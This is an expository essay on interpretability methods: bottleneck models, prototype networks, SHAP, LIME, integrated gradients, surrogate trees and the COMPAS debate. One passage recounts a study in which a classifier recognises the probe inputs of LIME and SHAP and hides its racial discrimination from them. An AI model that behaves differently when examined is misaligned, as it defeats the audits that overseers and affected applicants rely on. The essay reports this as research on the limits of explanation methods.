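Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is therefore benign. One model in the paper used 22 bird concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers that could carry any other information. Training also penalised it for wrong outputs when all the concepts were set to their true values. It reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a model designed not to leak, and also did better when users corrected concepts. For a typical species, about four of its five largest weights matched those of the non-leaky model, nearly as many as matched between two copies of the non-leaky model trained from different random starting settings.

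This is a good argument for using such models, since a much better answer with a partial explanation may be worth more than a poor answer with a complete one. But the 500 numbers are among the causes of the output, and a trace that lists only the named concepts leaves them out.

In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an ordinary network trained with the extra penalty, but with no penalty for inaccurate concept scores, also learned to respond well to corrections. Yet its own scores matched the concepts less closely than those of the non-leaky model (an AUC of about 0.81 against 0.94). Corrections test how the later part of a model uses a true value that someone supplies, so they are much weaker evidence of what the network's own score was measuring.

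### Neural-backed decision trees

Wan and colleagues keep the tree but don't choose its questions in advance. They start with a trained network, whose last layer has a list of weights for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". A program joins the two classes with the most similar weights, then keeps joining the most similar groups until all the classes are in one tree. The network then trains further, with a penalty each time it sends a picture down the wrong branch. To classify a new picture, the network computes the picture's features once, then at each branching point chooses the branch whose weights best match those features.

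These trees came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary networks on three sets of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, their accuracy was 75.3%, within 2 points of ordinary networks and about 14 points above the best competing tree-based method.

A picture of a cat might take the path "animal", "chordate", "carnivore", "cat". Each turn determines which classes are still possible, but the names come afterwards from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. A branch that leads to cats and dogs, for example, gets the name "mammal". The name describes what the classes have in common, which may not be what the network uses to choose the branch.

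Wan and colleagues tested the names with pictures of things that were not in the network's training data. Most elephants went to the "animal" branch. This is useful evidence, but they also found that the decisions depend on context, shape and colour. A network that relied partly on grass would also send many elephants to that branch. For ImageNet, they could name only some of the branching points, and a less accurate network produced a tree that grouped cats, frogs and aeroplanes together.

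### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains its output by comparing the input with stored examples. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, learns a set of small patches from the training pictures. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied a version with ten patches for each bird species. For a new picture, ProtoPNet finds the region most similar to each patch and computes a similarity score *s*ⱼ. The score for a species is the weighted sum Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ, and the network predicts the species with the highest score. ProtoTree puts the patches in a decision tree instead, and each node tests whether the picture contains something similar to its patch.

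The network measures similarity between its own internal numbers, so people may not see the resemblance behind a natural-sounding explanation such as "this wing looks like that wing". *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, reproduces a ProtoTree path with similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 for patches that may not look alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues found that specially designed noise, or even the marks that JPEG compression leaves in a picture, could make ProtoPNet's comparisons go wrong.

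Studies with people have mostly been discouraging:

- *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) had people judge 1,984 matches between a patch and a region. They considered the two conceptually close in 43% of cases for TesNet, the best method, and 40% for ProtoPNet.
- *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 people whether patches helped to identify a class. They found 27% of ProtoPNet's patches and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful.
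- Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation, including both prototype networks, on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to pick the correct prediction out of four by comparing explanations, they managed only about 40%.

Kim and colleagues also had to simplify ProtoTree. The full tree had 511 questions, with up to ten on a path, and it overwhelmed people in a pilot study. Participants in the main study therefore answered only the last two questions on a path.

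A similarity score of 0.99 affects the output exactly as the model's rules specify, even if a person would see little similarity. But the reader doesn't know which aspect of the region produced the score, such as its colour, its texture or a compression mark.

### Extensions to language and symbols

Some recent designs replace the list of scores with text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the system first converts the picture into a written caption, and a text classifier receives only the caption. For pictures from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, the researchers added one phrase typical of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. So the classifier uses the words in the caption. But whoever adds the phrase has to know the right answer, and the gain doesn't show that the original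 captions recorded what was in the pictures.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a better control. The researchers raised the scores of the concepts present in each picture, then repeated the test with the concept labels scrambled and the same number of scores raised. They concluded that the benefit depended on raising the right concepts, which is evidence that the concepts' names match what the scores do.

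Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, wants to build this kind of structure into large language models. Yang calls a model generatively interpretable if, while computing an output, it produces checkpoints that people can understand without a separate decoding tool, and changing a checkpoint affects the later computation. For example, a company could inspect a customer-service system's checkpoint for the size of a refund and correct it before the system pays out.

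Yang argues that a single bottleneck isn't enough for a language model, because it shows only one stage of a computation with many steps. But making everything readable would reduce the number of concepts the network can store. A network can store far more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which it couldn't do if each direction had to have one meaning. Yang therefore proposes several readable checkpoints with ordinary neural computation between them.

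The proposed way to do this is a neuro-symbolic model, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In NLProlog, an existing example, the checkpoints are the steps of a logical proof, and a neural network scores how similar the symbols in each step are. Such systems mostly work in narrow domains. A general one would need a vocabulary of symbols for nearly everything, which Yang considers too much for experts to build by hand. The Cyc project began trying to build one in the 1980s but has paused in recent years.

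Yang's paper presents an argument without experiments, so it doesn't show how much the checkpoints would reduce accuracy or speed. Engineers can guarantee the second condition by design. The first is harder to guarantee because a neural network still fills in the values. A proof step may contain "works for" because the network scored that phrase as similar enough to "advises", and the logic, though correct, will then carry the mistake forward. Discrete symbols leave less room for hidden information than decimal scores, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about a picture.

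### Which links are causal by construction

Suppose a bottleneck model calls a bird a cardinal and gives "red wings" as a reason. The design guarantees part of this explanation. If the model has no side channel, its output depends on the picture only through the concept scores, so we can calculate exactly what it would output with a different score for "red wings". We can do the same for a turn in a neural-backed tree or a similarity score in a prototype network.

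A score can still appear in the trace without being a cause of the particular output. The bird's crest and beak might have been enough for "cardinal" whatever the wing score was, just as applicant 2's clean payment record made no difference to the rejection. Anyone with the model can easily check this by changing the score and running the readable part again.

No calculation with the readable part can establish that the score is about red wings, since the calculation would be the same if the score were called "feature 17". To test the claim, someone has to change the colour of the wings in the pictures, leaving the rest of the bird alone, and see whether the score changes. They also have to change the rest of the bird and see whether the score stays the same.

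## Scores for input features: LIME, SHAP and gradient methods

Most models have no layer of named concepts between the input and the output. The usual way to explain such a model's decision is to score each input feature's contribution. American lenders have a legal reason to want these scores. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision.

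The methods all measure how the output responds to changes in the input, but they differ in which changes they consider and how they combine the results. The lender's tree is a good test for them, because we already know what caused its decisions.

### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of an input and runs the model on each. In a text it removes words, and in a photograph it replaces patches with the average of their surroundings. It then looks for a simple weighted sum that reproduces the model's outputs, counting copies more if they are closer to the original. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this as

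*ξ* = argmin over *g* of *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *f* is the model, *g* is the weighted sum, *L* is the squared gap between their outputs, *π* sets how much each copy counts, and *Ω* penalises complicated sums. The coefficients of the best *g* are the scores.

The scores depend heavily on *π*. The lender's tree has only four possible inputs. Suppose that each change to the applicant's features multiplies a copy's weight by *w*, and that we leave out the penalty. The tree doesn't determine *w*, so we have to choose it. Applicant 1's missed payment and high debt each get a score of *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 0.5 if all copies count equally, 0.33 if *w* is a half and 0.09 if *w* is a tenth. The scores shrink as *w* falls because changing only one of the two problems doesn't change the tree's decision for this applicant, and a small *w* gives little weight to the copy in which both change.

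### SHAP

In the 1950s the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, applies it to features. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in a set *S* have this input's values and the others vary. With *F* for the set of all features, the score of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

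where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In other words, we reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output changes when we reveal feature *i*, and average this over all possible orders.

Suppose the lender's tree outputs 1 for "decline" and 0 for "approve", and that missed payments and high debt are independent and each affect half of all applicants. Before we know anything about an applicant, the expected output is 0.75.

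For applicant 1, revealing the missed payment first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing the debt then adds nothing. If we reveal the debt first, the debt adds the 0.25 instead. Each feature's average contribution over the two orders is therefore +0.125.

For applicant 2, revealing the clean payment record first lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5, and the debt then raises it to 1. In the other order, the debt raises it from 0.75 to 1 and the payment record doesn't change it. The average changes are −0.125 for the payment record and +0.375 for the debt.

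| Applicant | Output | Score for payment record | Score for debt | Actual cause (payment question first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | decline | +0.125 | +0.125 | missed payment |
| 2 | decline | −0.125 | +0.375 | high debt |
| 3 | approve | −0.375 | −0.375 | both answers |

The scores for applicant 2 are better than the path in one way, because the minus sign shows that the clean record didn't count against the applicant. The scores for applicant 1 are worse than the path, because they give half of the credit to a debt that the tree never checked.

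Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between this output and the average output. A missing feature must get zero. A feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a good argument for using SHAP to divide up a total, but causes don't always divide up like that, since Applicant 1's missed payment caused the whole rejection, not half of it.

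With *n* features there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, so programs usually estimate the scores. Kernel SHAP estimates them using a version of LIME. Lundberg and Lee replaced LIME's heuristic choice of *π* with a weighting that makes the coefficients of LIME's weighted sum equal the Shapley values.

The scores also depend on how the unknown features vary. In the conditional version, they vary as they do among people who share the known values, and in the marginal version, as they do in the whole population. Suppose a model uses only debt, but people with high debt often miss payments. The conditional version gives a missed payment a nonzero score because it is evidence of debt, while the marginal version gives it zero. The marginal version is therefore better for finding out what the model uses, but it runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur in real people.

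### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

We can calculate a neural network's gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input number changes. A saliency map shows this rate for every pixel of a picture. The brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would affect the output most.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes in an input. Suppose a network's estimate of default risk rises by 5 percentage points for every $1,000 of debt up to $10,000 and stays level after that. For an applicant who owes $20,000, the gradient for debt is zero, because owing slightly more or less would not change the estimate. But the estimate is 50 points higher than it would be if the applicant had no debt.

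Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, measures the larger change. It starts from a baseline input *x′*, such as a black picture or an applicant with no debt, and averages the gradient along a straight line to the real input *x*:

*IGⱼ* = (*xⱼ* − *x′ⱼ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xⱼ* d*α*

In the example, the average gradient along the line is 2.5 points per $1,000, and multiplying by 20 gives a score of 50 points. Both the zero and the 50 are correct, but an applicant who saw only the 50 might pay off $5,000 and be surprised that the estimate hadn't changed.

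### Scores for two trees that compute the same function

LIME and the marginal version of SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. They therefore give the same scores for the lender's original tree and the one with the debt question first, although the two trees reject applicant 1 for different reasons.

Sundararajan and colleagues required that models computing the same function get the same scores, which they called implementation invariance. This is reasonable for describing the function, but it rules out the right answer about what happened in a particular run when those models reach the same output in different ways.

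Path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular version of SHAP, breaks the requirement. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, note that the widely used programs XGBoost and LightGBM include this version, which calculates *v*(*S*) by walking through the tree. According to *QuadraSHAP* (2026), the walk follows the input's branch at questions about features in *S*. At other questions it takes both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that took it.

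When the features are independent, this gives the same scores as the marginal version, so the table above holds for both of the lender's trees. But missed payments and high debt tended to occur together among the lender's 24 past borrowers. With those borrowers as the training data, applicant 2's scores are −0.125 and +0.625 from the original tree, and −0.104 and +0.604 from the other tree.

The differences can be much larger. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* constructs two trees that compute the same function and score almost equally well in training. In at least 27% of cases, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first for one tree than for the other. Liu and colleagues prove that the method's results can differ from the true SHAP values even with unlimited data.

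Although this method depends on the tree's structure, it doesn't recover what happened to applicant 1. It gives this applicant +0.25 for each feature in both trees, because either problem alone guarantees a rejection.

An older, unpublished method by Saabas comes closer. It follows only the input's path through the tree and credits each question with the resulting change in the average output. For applicant 1, the original tree gives +0.5 for the missed payment and 0 for the debt, and the other tree gives the reverse. These scores match the actual causes. But the method also gives applicant 2's clean record −0.25, although that record made no difference to the decision.

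### A score of zero for the feature that settled the output

Exact SHAP scores can be misleading even for a tiny tree. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives an example with three features. If the first feature is 1, the output is 0.5 whatever the others are. If the first feature is 0, the output depends on the other two:

- If the third feature is 0 or 2, the output is 0.
- If the third feature is 1, the output is 4.5 or 2.25, depending on the second feature.

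For an input whose features are 1, 1 and 2, the first feature guarantees the output of 0.5, and the other two are irrelevant. If all combinations are equally likely, the SHAP scores are 0 for the first feature, −0.0625 for the second and −0.25 for the third.

The zero arises because increases and decreases in the expected output happen to cancel out. When we know nothing else, learning that the first feature is 1 rules out the very high outputs, so the expected output falls from 0.8125 to 0.5. But if we already know that the third feature is 2, the output can only be 0 or 0.5, so learning that the first feature is 1 raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5.

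SHAP scores correctly describe how each fact shifts an expectation, but people often take a zero to mean "no effect". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 2021 study of who should be eligible for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the trial.

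### Why scores may say nothing about small changes

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores *Φⱼ* add up to the difference between the output and the average output over some background data *μ*:

Σⱼ *Φⱼ*(*f*, *μ*, *x*) = *f*(*x*) − *E*[*f*(*X*)], with *X* drawn from *μ*

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but plain gradients and LIME do not.

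For a model that sums separate functions of each feature, the two properties together imply that feature *j*'s score is *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) − *E*[*fⱼ*(*Xⱼ*)]. The score depends on the function's value at the input and its average over the background, but not on whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

For example, take two models that estimate risk from debt alone, with a single borrower who owes $30,000 as the background. Both models estimate a risk of 30% for that borrower and 50% for an applicant who owes $10,000, so the applicant's debt scores +20 points in both. But around $10,000, risk rises with debt in one model and falls with debt in the other, so paying off $1,000 would lower the applicant's estimated risk in the first model and raise it in the second.

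The proof does this for any behaviour near the input and any score. It keeps the behaviour near the input fixed and bends the function further away until the background average produces the desired score. This requires some background data outside the neighbourhood of the input, and a class of models rich enough to include such bent functions. That class can be neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models, and all of these methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover the lender's tree, since a yes-or-no feature can't change slightly.

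Suppose a user wants a rule that reads the scores and decides whether a model has behaviour A or behaviour B near the input. Let the specificity be the rule's chance of being right about a model with behaviour A, and the sensitivity its chance of being right about one with behaviour B, both in the worst case. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, so it already reaches this limit, and no rule can beat it.

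The theorem covers only the worst case. It shows that the scores guarantee nothing unless the user knows more about the model, but SHAP could still be useful for a particular network. It might work much better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a very simple family of curves, *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn at random. Under their assumptions about the background, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

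### Experiments on eight data sets

They also tested real networks. They trained ten on each of eight datasets: five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three sets of pictures. For 20 test cases per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network again. This gave them the true answers to two questions: whether raising the feature raises the output, and whether changing the feature makes the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparison cases. Then they checked how well the same questions could be answered from each method's scores.

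SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they also failed in many cases, and there was no way to predict which. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The results for pictures seem less damaging to me than those for tables, because the test looked at single pixels, and people usually look at whole regions of a heat map. But an applicant with a list of scores will want to know whether more or less of a feature would help, which SHAP failed to show.

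The researchers got their true answers by running the model on altered inputs, and they recommend that users do the same. Suppose the output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in a feature, and we want to detect any effect of at least *ε* within a distance *δ*. They show that *n* random queries can detect it with probability

1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

without ever raising a false alarm. If *L* is 1, *ε* is 0.01 and *δ* is 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. Queries succeed where scores fail because they measure the behaviour in question directly, while a score mixes it with behaviour far away.

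Testing many features together takes many queries. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an x-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. Someone also has to choose which queries to run. Like scores, queries use only inputs and outputs, so they would show applicant 1 that fixing either problem alone won't help, but not which problem the tree rejected them for.

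### Correlated features

When two features carry nearly the same information, even the order of the scores can be a matter of luck. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking reflects the model it describes, a stable one survives retraining, and a complete one ranks every feature without ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense.)

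The proof takes four lines. Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. The Rashomon set then contains some models that rely more on income and others that rely more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for some models and second for others. A stable ranking must be the same for all of them, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied. So no ranking can have all three properties.

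Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They think the true share is higher, because their survey had little power to detect milder cases. When two features are interchangeable, retraining with a new random seed reverses their ranking half the time.

Boosted trees make the problem worse. Whichever feature the program picks first supplies the information that the two share, so later trees gain less from using the other. In an idealised version, the first feature looks 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as important as the second, where *ρ* is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, that is nearly three times.

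Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP scores and report ties where the features are interchangeable. This reduced reversals to below 1%. It is good advice for someone who wants to know which features matter for a problem in general, but wrong for explaining a rejection, because the lender used only one model and the scores are averaged over at least 25.

Instability also isn't evidence that a score is unfaithful, because a faithful score has to change if the retrained model relies on a different feature. The theorem undermines the inference from "this model relied mostly on income" to "income is the most important factor".

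### Random weights and deliberate deception

Two earlier experiments badly damaged the reputation of post-hoc explanations. In one, from 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of neural networks with random numbers and made the heat maps again. Some methods produced much the same maps as before, so those maps can't have depended on what the network had learned. Plain gradient maps did change. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, acknowledge that explanations have looked reassuring even for untrained models.

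In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, which a second program can often distinguish from real people's data. Slack's team built a classifier that discriminated by race when the input looked real and used a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless feature.

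Randomising the weights has since become a common check on new heat-map methods, but it is only a minimum, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead people about what the network does. The deception is harder to prevent. Using only realistic inputs, as the conditional version of SHAP tries to do, makes deception more difficult, but that version can also give scores to features the model doesn't use. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues found that even when a model wasn't built to deceive, explanations may fail to reveal that it relies on a misleading feature if nobody already suspects this.

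### Two defences of post-hoc explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts Bilodeau and colleagues' results but argues that explanations can still produce scientific knowledge. Scientists often learn from simplified models they know are partly false. In Oh's view, an explanation can be useful in the same way if researchers state its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests.

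Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then found that fat cells were closer to the clusters of hormone-producing cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

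This is a good answer to the claim that an approximate explanation can't lead to knowledge. But the measurement is the evidence for the finding, and it would be just as good if the heat map had misrepresented the network. A rejected applicant usually has only the explanation, with no second study to check it.

Another of Oh's replies to Rudin is that interpretable models are approximations too, since they simplify the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model. This reply holds when we want to learn about diabetes, but not when we want to know how a model reached a decision. The lender's tree may wrongly predict who will repay, but its trace can't misstate how it reached its output, whereas a SHAP score can mislead people about both.

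Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations don't replicate a model's reasoning, but argue that they are still useful to doctors. In a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists who used heat maps to look for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the black box alone. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In some other studies, explanations made people rely too much on the system, or made people and the system together less accurate than they were without explanations.

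The radiologists' results show that post-hoc explanations can help people, contrary to what some critics say, but not that the heat maps were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted content words when it was right and punctuation when it was wrong, would also have improved people's decisions.

Hatherley and colleagues have better evidence in a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in the input. An explanation that reliably does this contains information about the model. But experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues show that whether an explanation does this depends on the method, the model and the change to the input, so someone has to test it in each case.

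The last part of their defence is that explanations help doctors to justify decisions. They point out that a good justification need not be the real reason. They imagine a manager who cites the budget when turning down a technical upgrade, but is really worried about how it would change the manager's own role. The budget may still be a good reason to say no, but they admit that finding the money wouldn't change the manager's mind. Similarly, a rejected applicant who pays off a debt because of its SHAP score could find that the decision stays the same.

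## Decision trees fitted to copy a neural network

A list of scores leaves out how the features combine. For a fuller explanation, someone can fit a small decision tree, called a surrogate model, to copy a neural network's outputs, then present the tree's path as the reason for the network's decision. This path looks just like a path in the lender's own tree, but the network made the decision.

### How to make the copy

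Researchers call this kind of copying distillation, and they call the original model the teacher. Suppose the lender now uses a neural network. Distilling it into a tree takes four steps:

1. Collect inputs, such as past loan applications, and invent more if there are too few.
2. Run the network on every input and record its output.
3. Train a tree on these pairs with a program such as CART. The right answer for each applicant is now the network's output, not whether the person repaid.
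4. Compare the tree with the network on inputs that were not in the tree's training data.

The last step measures fidelity. For a tree *T*, a network *f* and a set of test inputs *D*, it is

Fidelity(*T*, *f*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1[*T*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)]

where the sum covers every *x* in *D*, and the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ.

This approach began with TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The lower questions in an ordinary decision tree rest on few training cases, because most cases have gone down other branches. Craven and Shavlik saw that a tree copying a network can avoid this problem, because the network can label any number of generated inputs. TREPAN therefore generated inputs that fitted the path so far, and used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

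Across four data sets, trees with at most 15 questions each agreed with the networks they copied on 85.7% to 95.9% of cases. On the heart disease data, the tree matched the network for 94.1% of patients. It classified 81.8% of patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree trained directly on the data.

Fidelity is an average, so it doesn't show where the errors are. If the lender's network approves 90% of applicants, a tree that has no questions and approves everyone has a fidelity of 90%. It is wrong about every applicant the network rejected, and those applicants are the most likely to want an explanation.

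### Copying a series of decisions

Some networks make a series of decisions, for example to steer a car, and each action changes the situation, or state, that the network faces next. A decision tree trained to copy the network using only the network's own drives has examples with the car near the middle of the road. Once a small mistake by the tree takes the car towards the edge, the tree has no examples to follow and will probably make more mistakes.

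*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how quickly a copy's mistakes can accumulate. If the copy errs with probability *ε* in the states that the teacher reaches, it can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed constant.

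Their solution, DAgger, trains the copy on the states that the copy itself reaches. It first fits a copy to the teacher's runs. Then it lets the copy act, records every state the copy reaches, and looks up what the teacher would have done there. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new copy to all of them, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

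VIPER adapts this method to decision trees. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, point out that some states matter much more than others. When a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, a wrong push usually does little harm, but it can lose everything if the pole is about to fall. VIPER therefore picks training examples in proportion to

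*V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward the teacher can expect from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total it can expect if it takes action *a* first. When *a* is the worst possible action, the difference is the expected reward lost by taking it. VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which the copy with higher fidelity, of two, performs worse. It differs from the teacher in very few states but earns no reward, while the other copy differs in a large share of states and earns almost as much as the teacher.

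### Two cases from 2026

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated grid with 14 substations. The network could choose from 219 actions, most of which change how equipment is connected. They then fitted a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18, using only states in which some power line was above 85% of its limit. The tree's action was the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states and among its top three in 99.9%. The 99.9% figure was easier to reach because two of the 219 actions accounted for a large share of the network's choices.

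Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted decision trees to copy the networks of five simulated drones that search a grid for targets and send each other coded messages. At a depth of 15, each tree had about 1,800 questions and a fidelity of 97.9%. Such a tree is too large for a person to read in full, but a program can analyse it. Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a probabilistic model and checked 18 requirements using PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in such a model.

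The model met 16 of the requirements, including all five on safety. For example, the probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. It failed a requirement that the drones capture every target within 200 steps at least half the time (they did so 43.8% of the time), and another on how the drones divided up the work.

These results describe the trees, but the networks were meant to fly the drones. If a tree differs from its network with probability *ε* at each step, the network's probability of a collision over *H* steps could exceed the figure calculated for the tree by as much as *Hε*. With 200 steps and an *ε* of 2.1%, *Hε* is 4.2, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a collision probability below 1% would require the tree to differ from the network in at most 3.5 of every 100,000 decisions.

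Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. The networks' three reported safety figures were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees', but their rate of capturing every target was 4.4 points higher. This is consistent with where the trees and networks disagreed, since 68% of the disagreements happened in crowded areas and only 7% close to a collision. These results are good evidence that the networks are safe in this simulation, but most of that evidence comes from running the networks, which doesn't require a tree.

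### Whether an imperfect copy can explain anything

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and we wouldn't need the original. A tree that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the tree nor the network.

The first part of this argument is convincing, but the conclusion is too strong. The lender can run both models on every applicant and withhold the tree's path whenever their decisions differ. If the path suggests that paying off a debt would lead to approval, the lender can check by changing the debt in the application and running the network again. An approximation can be useful if its users know where it fails and by how much. The drones show how hard it can be to get a guarantee, but the lender doesn't need one that covers 200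 decisions in a row.

These checks compare only outputs, though, and two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. For example, the lender's two trees from earlier have 100% fidelity to each other. If the lender made decisions with one tree and explained them with the other, applicant 1 would hear about a problem that the deciding tree never checked, and comparing outputs could not reveal the mistake.

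### The dispute about COMPAS and race

The lender's trees use the same two features, but when features are correlated, a copy can rely on one that the original doesn't use. This possibility is central to a long dispute about the COMPAS risk score.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, but not the formula behind them. The surrogate model in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* is a logistic regression, not a tree. It predicted whether each of 6,172 defendants had a medium or high score rather than a low one, using their race, age, sex, prior offences, type of charge and whether they reoffended within two years.

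The regression gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score to a white man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and doesn't reoffend. For a black man with the same record, the chance is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. ProPublica wrote in its news story that this test "isolated the effect of race". COMPAS doesn't ask about race, as ProPublica acknowledged, so any effect would have to come through its other questions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison.

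In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) repeated the regression and got a similar result, but they rejected the conclusion. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data. If the regression represents the effect of age badly, race can make up for the error and look important even if COMPAS doesn't use it. ProPublica's published regression used three age bands, not the straight-line effect of age that Rudin, Wang and Coker describe. The bands are also crude, since they treat a 25-year-old like a 45-year-old.

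To estimate the real effect of age, the researchers looked at the lowest scores at each age, which often belonged to people with no criminal record. These scores fell quickly with age among young people and more slowly among older ones. They subtracted this curve from everyone's score and trained several kinds of model to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. With boosted trees, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. For every model that used race, another was almost as accurate without it.

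This shows that an accurate surrogate that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS does. By the same reasoning, an accurate surrogate without race doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race and its proxies. The errors were slightly lower with race in all eight comparisons, and the researchers had none of the answers about work, education or drug use. They suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and say that only its designers could check this.

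A better approach is to look at many surrogates instead of one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) considers every model in a broad class that predicts COMPAS scores well, and finds the upper and lower limits on how much these models rely on race and sex. It concludes that race, sex and their proxies are probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can verify.

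The dispute has little effect on another of ProPublica's findings. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. This finding compares recorded scores with recorded outcomes, so it doesn't depend on any theory of how COMPAS works. People disagree about whether such a gap is unfair.

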